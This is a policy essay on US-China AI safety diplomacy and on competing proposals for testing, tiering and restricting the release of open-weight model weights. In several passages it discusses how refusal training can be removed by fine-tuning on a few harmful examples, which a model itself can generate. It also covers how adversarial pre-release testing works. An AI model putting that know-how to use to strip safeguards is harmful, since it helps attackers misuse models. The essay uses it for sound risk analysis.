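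They agree with the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer that the talks should aim at "a shared understanding of risk" and at best practices for reducing it. Their first list of risks covers models that help with cyberattacks, models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models whose mistakes could badly damage critical infrastructure. For each risk, officials would compare how they test models before release and how they fix the problems the tests find. The tests would include red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. If something urgent happened between meetings, one side would contact the other.

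Some Chinese experts want much the same. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China, one Tsinghua University scholar calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers technical exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), also at Tsinghua, supports practical cooperation alongside competition. Tsinghua scholars have met American experts on this subject for years, so they may favour cooperation more than the officials who would have to carry it out.

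MacCarthy and Schonander reject two plans more ambitious than their own. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments trust each other too little for either plan. They say red lines and restrictions on releases might come later, after the exchanges have built some confidence.

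An exchange of this kind doesn't need inspectors, because a government that tests models for fear of attacks on its own hospitals has little reason to cheat on the tests. But when governments act in parallel, each takes only the measures that are worthwhile for itself, as better testing probably is. Moonshot would lose customers and publicity if a new model were held back for three months, while much of the benefit would go to people in other countries. Beijing might agree to the delay in return for something, but nobody offers anything in talks without bargaining.

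The two authors accept that limit and would handle export controls separately from the talks. McGuire, who wants the controls tightened, agrees. The two authors also rule out asking for Chinese access to the strongest American closed models. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and Triolo calls the idea "politically radioactive". The authors also reject a trade in which Washington would let China buy more powerful chips if Beijing restricted its open models.

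### Why they would not ask China to stop publishing

MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to discuss how to secure open-weight models, a problem nobody has solved for American or Chinese ones. The two sides could compare ways to make refusal training harder to remove and ways to measure what a model will do once someone removes it. If MOFCOM has to judge a model that anyone will be able to retrain, those measurements would help it more than a refusal score.

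They think pressing China to restrict open release in the talks would be a mistake. Chinese companies rely on open release to spread their models at home and abroad, so Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back a competitor in the name of safety. Events since July support that prediction. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks in September because it feared losing the AI race. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Pakistan, a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, warned at the UN Security Council that month against safety measures becoming "instruments of denial of technology".

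Their other reason is American policy. A Biden administration report of July 2024 recommended no restrictions on open models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised the models' "geostrategic value". American negotiators would be asking China to restrict something the US government encourages.

The first reason is weaker now than when the essay appeared. Three months later, in Announcement 48, MOFCOM proposed export controls on the weights of the largest Chinese models. Without asking China to abandon anything, an American official can ask how the ministry will test a model before it approves a release. MacCarthy and Schonander also exaggerate in calling China's models almost all open source, since ByteDance and Alibaba keep some of their strongest ones closed.

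### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. The governments published separate accounts of the meeting, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds no substantive agreement in them.

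In August 2024 China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, met the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. According to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, the Chinese account of their meeting pointed to a second round of intergovernmental talks on AI. That round took place two years later.

The leaders did agree on one point in the meantime. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi both said that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander offer this as a model for what technical talks might produce. Each government already thought the policy wise and would have followed it whatever the other did, so they only had to arrange when and how to announce it. The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

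Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". The Chinese foreign ministry said, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, and talks were the only commitment in both accounts.

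### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

Lower-level contacts resumed over the summer. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries also signed principles on emerging technologies.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media reported only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). The two men kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), although Roytburg lists looser controls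 among Xi's main requests for the summit that week. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting Geneva.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes. But on 25 and 26 September the two governments published nearly identical passages, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments established a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, promised another exchange in the autumn, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

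The channel is the most concrete agreement the two governments have reached on AI, but much of it is still undecided. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had not said publicly by mid-November who would staff it, what would happen after an alert, or which incidents would be serious enough to report. So neither government has yet bound itself to report any particular incident.

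Bessent came closest to MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal in a speech in New York on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an American expectation rather than a joint commitment. He added that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

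Nine days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit. They met even though China had objected to Commerce's rule on overseas data centres, announced three days before the meeting. The two governments' accounts of what they have agreed since September differ in several places.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
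| Date of the next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Rules for AI, 24 September | Trump: leave AI "exactly where it is", which is also China's position | Xi: keep AI development "always under human control" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: humans involved in military decisions | Xi: coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

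The difference over names matters little, since it only reflects Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". His claim about China's position in September was wrong or soon out of date, because MOFCOM proposed its controls on AI exports three weeks later.

The Shenzhen accounts are harder to reconcile. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a press briefing on 20 November without saying what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had earlier resisted new rules on AI, so the phrase may mean he has changed his mind, but it commits him to very little. Xi's words come from the Chinese state news agency via Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and state an aim rather than a rule.

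Bessent was more specific the same day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. Neither appeared in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the narrower nuclear statement of 2024 remains the firmer understanding.

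As of early December, the leaders had last met in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The leaders' next chance to meet is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

So far the talks mostly resemble an exchange without bargaining. The governments have traded nothing for the channel, and a new chip rule did not stop the leaders from meeting. But the people in charge are not much like the specialists MacCarthy and Schonander have in mind. A treasury secretary and a vice premier are a better match than the delegations in Geneva, but both work mainly on economic policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders who lack agencies able to test models, set thresholds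 and follow through will end up with "a channel rather than a process".

### Whether open weights are on the agenda

The passages on AI that the two governments published in September do not mention open weights. Neither does the Chinese foreign ministry's May statement or Xi's reported sentence in Shenzhen about AI. In his November speech, Bessent talked about testing models before release, which could include open-weight ones, but he is not reported to have said whether a company should publish its weights.

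Press reports of the agenda also suggest other priorities. Before the Washington summit, Asia Times expected the AI discussion to focus mainly on frontier-model risks and intellectual property. Intellectual property presumably meant distillation, which American agencies and MOFCOM had argued about earlier that month. The September passages on AI don't mention intellectual property either.

Bessent's remark in May about "nonstate actors" comes closest to addressing open models. If he meant it literally, a protocol to keep powerful models from such actors would rule out open release, because anyone can download K3. But he was probably thinking of closed models, because K3 did not exist yet and MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to Anthropic's announcement in April that it would not release Mythos publicly. The Chinese confirmation did not repeat the phrase.

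The agreed subject, "risks and benefits", is broad enough for either government to raise open weights without a new mandate. But China has not agreed to limit them, and no official text shows that the United States has asked it to.

### What unofficial talks have proposed

Experts can discuss subjects that officials avoid, because what experts say doesn't commit their governments. Nobody formally represents a government in a Track II dialogue, such as the one on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since October 2019. Track 1.5 dialogues also include officials. One in Beijing in August 2026 brought together Chinese agencies, think tanks and the Asia Society, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

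Members of both delegations have published essays on criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who might misuse AI. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan opens the collection with three proposals. The two countries could adopt common guidelines on what models should refuse to do, so that attackers could not switch to the less restrictive country's models. They could tell each other about people who have tried to misuse models, including the prompts those people used. And they could set up emergency channels, which the governments have since agreed to do.

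His first two proposals work best for closed models. A company can enforce guidelines on a service it runs, but anyone who has downloaded K3 can train it to ignore them. Information about misuse comes largely from the records of companies that host models, and Moonshot has no records of how a copy is used on someone else's machine.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, agrees with Chan and sets conditions for cooperation. It should deal with specific dangers rather than political values, proceed in small steps that build trust, and leave room for economic development. Qi suggests that both countries adopt baseline safeguards in parallel, starting with models' answers about chemical and biological weapons. This proposal is close to MacCarthy and Schonander's position, so the idea seems to have some support on the Chinese side.

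Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that help arms-control inspectors. He also thinks such measures will work only if the major powers act with shared purpose, and he ends by calling for a settlement between China and Taiwan. If he is right, technical talks depend on political conditions that technical experts cannot create.

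Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese contributor, argues that the two governments need not limit each other's AI development and should instead aim to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors. With a closed model, a company can do this by refusing certain customers while still improving the model. With an open-weight model, the surest way to keep the weights from a criminal group is not to publish them, but Beijing regards publication as part of how China develops AI. Zheng's distinction between limiting development and restricting access therefore fails for the models that are hardest to control. Qi leans towards accepting the risk, preferring stronger institutions and technical safeguards to broad limits on the spread of capabilities.

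### Whether safety methods also make models more capable

A method that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, so technical talks might help China catch up. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) examines this worry using the example of permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. During the Cold War the United States shared lock technology with the Soviet Union, because a rogue or accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans. It did not share the technology with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that a more confident Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger.

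RAND gives several examples from AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings. The technique can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to repeat Communist Party ideology. Someone could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

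RAND therefore considers it safer to avoid technical subjects and talk about risk-management procedures, thresholds for concern and incident reporting. Americans might learn something from China about reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. This programme is more cautious than MacCarthy and Schonander's, which includes testing protocols and alignment, the work of making models do what their users intend.

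One reply is that China's researchers will discover the same methods anyway. RAND partly accepts this but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. No lead remains to protect in training with human feedback, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the technique publicly in 2017 and Chinese developers already use it.

Tests are harder to share. When CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, it included two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on. If CAISI gave the questions to a Chinese ministry and they reached DeepSeek, the company's next score would mean much less, and worked answers to hacking problems would be good training material. Officials could avoid most of this risk by explaining how they build a test and which results would worry them, without sharing the questions.

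A permissive action link on a nuclear weapon has to work against a thief or rogue officer who physically holds the weapon. Refusal training fails in the equivalent situation for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train it away. Neither country has a finished safeguard that survives retraining, but they could share research on one. Of all the methods under discussion, this probably adds the least to what a model can do. But the concern about Pakistan also applies here, because Beijing might trust an imperfect safeguard too much and let companies publish models it would otherwise have held back.

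### What a warning can do once the weights are public

An alert can't recall a model that thousands of people may already have, so critics could reasonably question the value of an incident channel. Its value depends on who sends the warning, what it contains and when it arrives.

Suppose a criminal group removes K3's refusals, runs the model on rented servers and breaks into a hospital network in Ohio. According to EconoTimes, Bessent sees the channel as a way for each side to warn the other about incidents involving its own models. That works for a closed model, whose developer can see what it is doing and shut it down. But Moonshot would know nothing about the hospital attack. American investigators would probably find out first, so the warning would have to go from the victim's government to the developer's.

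Beijing couldn't disable the group's copy, but it could warn Chinese hospitals that use the same software. The same would be true in reverse if the first victim were in Chengdu. Speed matters because a model can turn a published security fix into a working attack before users receive the fix, as Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed. If one government saw criminals doing this, a prompt warning could lead the browser's developer to send out the update sooner, which would close the flaw to every attacker, whichever model they used.

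A warning could also go to the companies that host K3. Few people own enough hardware to run it, so many attackers will rent access from a host that can see their requests. If the warning included the group's account details or typical prompts, hosts in both countries could look for the group and cut off its access. Hosts couldn't cut off groups that run the model on machines they control, which is easier to do with smaller models.

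The channel might also stop one government from blaming the other. Chan describes an attacker who makes an operation seem to come from another country. A Chinese model in the attacker's toolkit would increase suspicion of Beijing, although it would not prove who used it. A speaker in a CISS transcript warns that where mistrust is deep, governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. A denial alone would achieve little, because a guilty government would send one too. Server records or an arrest would be more persuasive.

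All of this assumes that the other side will respond. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, partly modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when both sides see practical value in them. But politics has interrupted even the maritime talks, which China cancelled in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until 2024.

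A warning would be most useful before the weights were released. British and American testers published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights. If they had found that K3 could reliably take over a user's computer, American officials could have told Beijing privately and in detail, in time for the Chinese government to order a delay. But a worrying test result is not obviously an "incident", and neither government has said whether the channel would be used to share such results.

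## The case for agreed rules on releasing weights

If American testers learned that an unreleased Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could now warn Beijing. The two governments have not agreed on what Beijing should do in response. Several researchers want to settle that in advance, with common rules on which models' weights a company may publish and what tests it must run first. Their proposals range from a working group with no powers to a treaty that allows military force.

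### A working group, then shared standards

Soon after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, argued in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually good subject for two governments that distrust each other. American media had reported that non-state actors' misuse of open-source tools was one of three AI topics planned for the summit, though neither government confirmed it. Loke and Casper's argument relies on three premises.

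The first premise is that both governments want open models to thrive. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses them, and open release is part of Beijing's industrial strategy. Loke and Casper add that open models make AI look less like a race with one winner, because people everywhere can use a published model no matter who built it. This premise supports mild rules better than strict ones. A government that values open models has reason to keep them from being discredited, but also to resist a rule that would keep its best ones closed.

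Loke and Casper's second premise is that a disaster would hurt both countries. They warn of a "Chernobyl Moment", an accident that turns the public against a whole technology, and expect a serious incident with an open model to cause a backlash in both countries. The harm could occur outside the developer's country. Chinese companies made 41% of the models that people download from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site. They conclude that neither country can protect itself through its own rules alone, and that separate rules will become harder to align the longer they last.

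The third premise is that anyone can inspect published weights. To check a closed Chinese model, an American official has to trust the developer or get access to its servers. The official can download an open model and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Chinese institutions do similar work. According to Loke and Casper, a government-linked think tank has tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. However, outsiders can begin this testing only once the weights are public, so a rule meant to stop a release needs evidence from another source.

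Loke and Casper would begin with a technical working group of policy and technical experts. The group, advised by the leading developers, would meet regularly to share concerns and best practices. MacCarthy and Schonander want something close to this, but Loke and Casper expect the group to lead to shared standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps later to red lines for both open and closed models.

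They don't say who would decide whether a model met the standards, what result would count as a failure, or what would happen to a company that released the weights anyway. Their premises don't settle these questions either, because two governments can agree that a disaster would be terrible and that models can be tested, yet disagree about how much help with a pathogen a model should be allowed to give.

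### Controls on laboratories

Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, concentrates on biological weapons in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, an essay for the research institute Pacific Forum. He distinguishes two ways AI might help people make them. A general model could give someone the information needed to create a dangerous pathogen. Specialised models called biological design tools might help identify harmful new agents and produce more of them, though Goldsmith says they apparently cannot yet produce anything dangerous on a large scale.

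The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, offers little protection against either. Its drafters expected states to be the ones developing such weapons, through complex supply chains. The convention has no system for verifying compliance, and Goldsmith says past violations have gone unpunished.

He recommends that American intelligence agencies watch open-source communities and dark-web forums for people working together on harmful biological models, and that they not rule out sharing what they find with China. He also recommends that governments agree on standards for screening what commercial and research laboratories develop, warning that someone could currently send an agent like smallpox to a laboratory for development. He would start with American allies and seek China's cooperation in good faith, although he expects protests about how far the standards reach.

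Goldsmith wants common norms for open models but proposes no rule on publishing weights. Under his plan, intelligence officers and laboratories would make the decisions, mostly after a model was public, using forum posts and customers' orders as evidence. He names no penalty for laboratories or countries that ignore the standards.

His plan has one advantage over any rule about weights, which is that it still works after a model is released. A laboratory can refuse a suspicious order years later, whichever model the customer used. But screening won't stop someone who has their own laboratory, and if only some countries adopt the standards, customers can order from laboratories in the others.

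### Access in tiers

In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and added extra protections. The same month DeepSeek published an updated version of R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of capability. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, uses this contrast to argue for common standards. As the report acknowledges, the index didn't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4. But no common standard required DeepSeek to check whether R1 could give such help before publishing it.

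They propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Their scheme has roughly four levels:

- anyone can download the model, which they expect to remain suitable for most models;
- only approved researchers can download it, much as they apply for medical data from the UK Biobank;
- researchers can experiment with it in a "sandbox" but never receive the weights;
- the developer doesn't release it.

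Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. The developer would test its model before release and could present the evidence as a "safety case", a structured argument that states exactly what is safe about a system and supports each claim. Özcan and colleagues would like a formal international standard eventually, but think the usual process for setting one is too slow for AI.

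Setting a threshold is difficult even for one kind of weapon. In 2025 the US National Academies and RAND each published a report on AI and biology. The National Academies examined biological design tools and found that they could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND tested general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both concluded that making a weapon still took a lot of human expertise. Özcan and colleagues point out that the National Academies report suggests continued monitoring and the RAND report suggests acting sooner, so an institute's threshold would depend partly on which kind of model concerned it.

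The second level also has a weakness. If an approved researcher leaks a model's weights, the whole model is public, and the developer can no longer put it in a stricter tier. When a researcher misuses medical records, by contrast, the database's operators can cut off their access and keep the other data safe.

Özcan and colleagues call for enforceable standards but don't name a penalty. They argue that a developer's licence is not enough, because Chinese researchers reportedly adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use even though the licence prohibited it.

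### Green, yellow and red

In November 2026 the developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a more detailed scheme, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It covers only open models close to the frontier in a dangerous field. Casper was among those who commented on it.

Before release, the developer would train its own model to cause harm, or edit the weights directly, to find out the most harm a skilled attacker could do with it. This addresses the problem with CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, which left the model's refusal training intact. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo such training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. OpenAI researchers ran this kind of test in 2025 by training an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse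 and comparing it with other open and closed models.

Auditors would also get full access to the weights and to what happens inside the model as it runs. The developer would then estimate the "marginal risk", or how much risk the model adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. A model stronger than the best closed ones would need an outside audit and the most thorough testing, while one well behind them would need much less.

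The developer would use the results to put the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It could publish the weights of a green model, but would restrict access to a yellow one or release it in stages. A red model has crossed a line set out in a companion document by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the developer would suspend its release until a new evaluation. If a model turned out to be red after its weights were published, only hosts, platforms and others outside the company could still limit the damage.

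Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can cope. Tse and colleagues say that the same model could be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another. That is a reasonable way to decide where to offer a closed service, but published weights reach every country on the same day, including those whose laboratories screen nothing. They don't say which country's defences should count. If the weakest defences count, the threshold has to be very strict.

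The test of marginal risk also gives careful developers a way around the rule. Once one company has released a model with a dangerous ability, the next can argue that its own model adds little risk. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk add up, and recommend that developers periodically review their thresholds.

They present Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The release gave defenders some time, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai would ever put one of its own models in the red zone. The framework leaves that decision to the developer, with no penalty for getting it wrong.

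### A treaty that acts on training

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group. It aims to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, which Scher and colleagues think could wipe out humanity. They accept that no government is ready to sign their draft.

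None of its articles forbids publishing weights. Instead, the treaty would stop companies from training powerful models in the first place, whether open or closed:

| Computing used in a training run | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |

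By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, training K3 on as much text as Kimi K2 would take

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 FLOP,

or ten times the limit. Moonshot could not lawfully train a successor of that size, so there would be no weights to publish. For models in the middle band, an American inspector could stop a Chinese company's training run and a Chinese inspector could stop an American one. None of the other proposals gives either government a veto of this kind.

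Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public. They would therefore prohibit further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. This limit would prevent major improvements, but it wouldn't stop someone from removing a model's refusals. Training K3 on 10 million fragments of harmful text would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that would need approval.

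The draft's limits on hardware would do more to restrict the use of K3. Anyone with chips that together have more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and K3's weights take up 1,560, so a user would need such a facility to hold the whole model in the chips' memory. But a model with 750 billion parameters, stored in the same format, would take up about 420 gigabytes and could run outside one. The inspectors would also be looking mainly for prohibited training, so they might not notice what someone was using an existing model to do.

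The draft also prohibits conducting or publishing some research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in about two years a company could train a model as capable as K3 while staying within the 10^24 limit. A technical report like the one Moonshot published with K3 might violate the research prohibition if it explained how to train models with much less computing.

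A government that broke the treaty could face sanctions or have to give up chips. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres. An executive council would rule on violations by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so it seems neither could be found in violation without its own consent. But a member could use force without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards, so enforcement between the two countries would depend on whether one was willing to attack the other.

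Scher and colleagues suggest much more modest first steps. They want the United States to work with China now on standards for open weights and for testing models' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is close to Loke and Casper's plan. Later, the two governments would notify each other before major training runs and deployments. This notice would give testers a chance to examine a model before its weights were public.

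### Would the rules favour American companies?

A rule against publishing the weights of the strongest models would still let companies sell access to them. This would help the companies with the most chips, which are mainly American. Companies short of chips, such as Moonshot, could no longer rely on outside hosts to run their strongest models for users they can't serve themselves. The rule would also seem to confirm David Sacks's charge that closed-model companies want their open competitors eliminated. Tse and colleagues list more competition among the benefits of open weights. Yet they would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer cannot control what happens after release.

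One reply is that a narrow rule would affect few models. Developers might also be able to publish a strong model without its most dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed hazardous material from the training data. The resulting models resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. But users can give a model the missing information in documents, and researchers don't yet know which texts give a model which abilities.

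Filtering training data is promising for biology, where developers can leave out specialised material, but much less so for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skills. A common rule on biological weapons would therefore burden open developers much less than one on cyberattacks.

### Would only careful companies obey?

A rule on publishing weights would have to bind only the companies that train frontier models, not everyone who might misuse them. Few companies can afford the training, and governments know who most of them are. Critics can also object that criminals ignore rules, but criminals download frontier models rather than train them, so the rule would not depend on their compliance.

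This reply works only if the rule is compulsory. Özcan and colleagues warn that under a voluntary scheme, one company can hold back a model while a competitor publishes something just as dangerous. The competitor then gets the users, and the first company's restraint achieves little. China's draft export catalogue could let MOFCOM enforce a rule, if officials used the filing requirement to examine models. American law has no equivalent for developers that want to publish their weights. Even if both countries passed laws, developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, would still be free to publish.

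### Is it containment under another name?

Loke and Casper admit that both governments may be tempted to "weaponize safety standards". MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to suspect this, and it would have some reason to, because American companies already keep their strongest models closed. A promise not to publish such models would change very little for OpenAI, while Moonshot could lose a large part of its business.

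Limits on releases also have some support in China. Z.ai helped write a framework under which it would suspend some of its own releases, and Huang Li's proposed list of banned releases covers models that help with biological or chemical weapons. A test for such help would not depend on a model's political opinions, unlike the ideological test that the former American diplomat proposed.

However, China's support for a limit doesn't mean it would burden both countries equally. Washington could better address this by accepting obligations that also affect American companies, such as applying the same biological test to closed models before they go on sale. Loke and Casper leave room for this, since their eventual red lines would also cover closed models.

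### One dangerous model under each proposal

Suppose a company in Beijing has trained a large general-purpose model that refuses questions about dangerous pathogens. Once someone removes the refusals, the model gives a biology graduate serious help making a biological weapon, much more than earlier models or a search engine could. The company plans to publish the weights.

| Proposal | Before release | In the week after |
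|---|---|---|
| Loke and Casper | Nothing until the two countries agree on standards | Officials can compare test results in the working group |
| Goldsmith | Nothing | Agencies watch forums and may exchange intelligence; laboratories screen what they develop |
| Özcan and colleagues | The company tests the model against a safety institute's threshold, then limits access or doesn't release it | National response teams look for misuse; agencies tighten control of laboratory equipment and materials |
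| Tse and colleagues | The company trains a copy to do harm, lets auditors in, and suspends release if the model is red | The company changes the rating to red; platforms and hosts restrict access |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP, the company may not train the model; from 10^22 to 10^24, both countries' inspectors must approve | If the training broke the treaty, Beijing must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain within five days |

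The decision to release a model depends heavily on how the company tests it. If the company only asks questions and counts refusals, the model looks safe. Tse and colleagues require the company to remove the model's refusals before testing, so their method is the most likely to find a danger. If it did, the company would have to suspend its own release, perhaps after spending a great deal on training. Özcan and colleagues would have a safety institute set the threshold, which gives the company less room to choose a convenient one.

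The treaty would prevent this model if training it took more than 10^24 FLOP. It might be less effective against a specialised biology model. Scher and colleagues encourage research on medicine and drug discovery, and would let the treaty's technical body allow training above the limit for medical technology. Their main concern is general intelligence, but a narrow model could be dangerous in biology without much general intelligence. A model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

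Now suppose the company's tests miss the danger, it publishes on schedule, and American testers discover the danger on Wednesday. Under Loke and Casper's plan, the testers would have people in Beijing to call, though neither side would have promised to act. Under the framework, the company could ask Hugging Face and its Chinese counterparts to take down the weights, and ask hosts to block dangerous requests. Neither step would stop anyone who already had a copy and the hardware to run it.

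The treaty does not prohibit publishing the weights, so if the training had been lawful, the American government would have no grounds for a complaint under it. If the training had been unlawful and the American government complained that Wednesday, the Chinese government would have until the following Monday, a week after the release, to provide an explanation.

By then, a person with a private copy could get instructions from the model but would still need biological material and somewhere to work. Goldsmith's screening standards and the equipment controls that Özcan and colleagues recommend could stop them at that stage. Either government could introduce these measures domestically without waiting for an agreement on weights.

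## Can commitments on open weights be checked?

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical talks in which neither the US nor China promises anything, so there would be nothing to check. Agreed rules on releasing weights depend on promises, and each government would want to know whether the other's developers were keeping them. A developer could promise to test a model before publishing its weights, to build in safeguards that survive further training, or to keep the weights private if the model exceeds some threshold. Each promise would leave different evidence, and a foreign government could use that evidence to stop a release only if it received it before the weights were published.

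### Why the best evidence comes too late

Loke and Casper are right that published weights are easier to check than a closed model. The developer of a closed model can limit testers' requests, recognise their accounts or change the model between tests. Testers who have the weights can study the model's internals and see how it behaves after further training, and another laboratory can repeat their work on an identical file. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no way to verify whether developers applied their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. Outsiders can at least find out whether a published model's safeguards work, although they still can't tell what the developer tested before release.

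But outsiders find out late. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, and CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July, 25 days later. CAISI left the model's refusal training intact, and it would have taken longer to find out what a skilled attacker could do with the model. If CAISI had found something alarming in a closed model, the developer could have switched it off that day. Outsiders could not begin a full examination of GLM-5.2 until they had the weights, and by then everyone else had them too.

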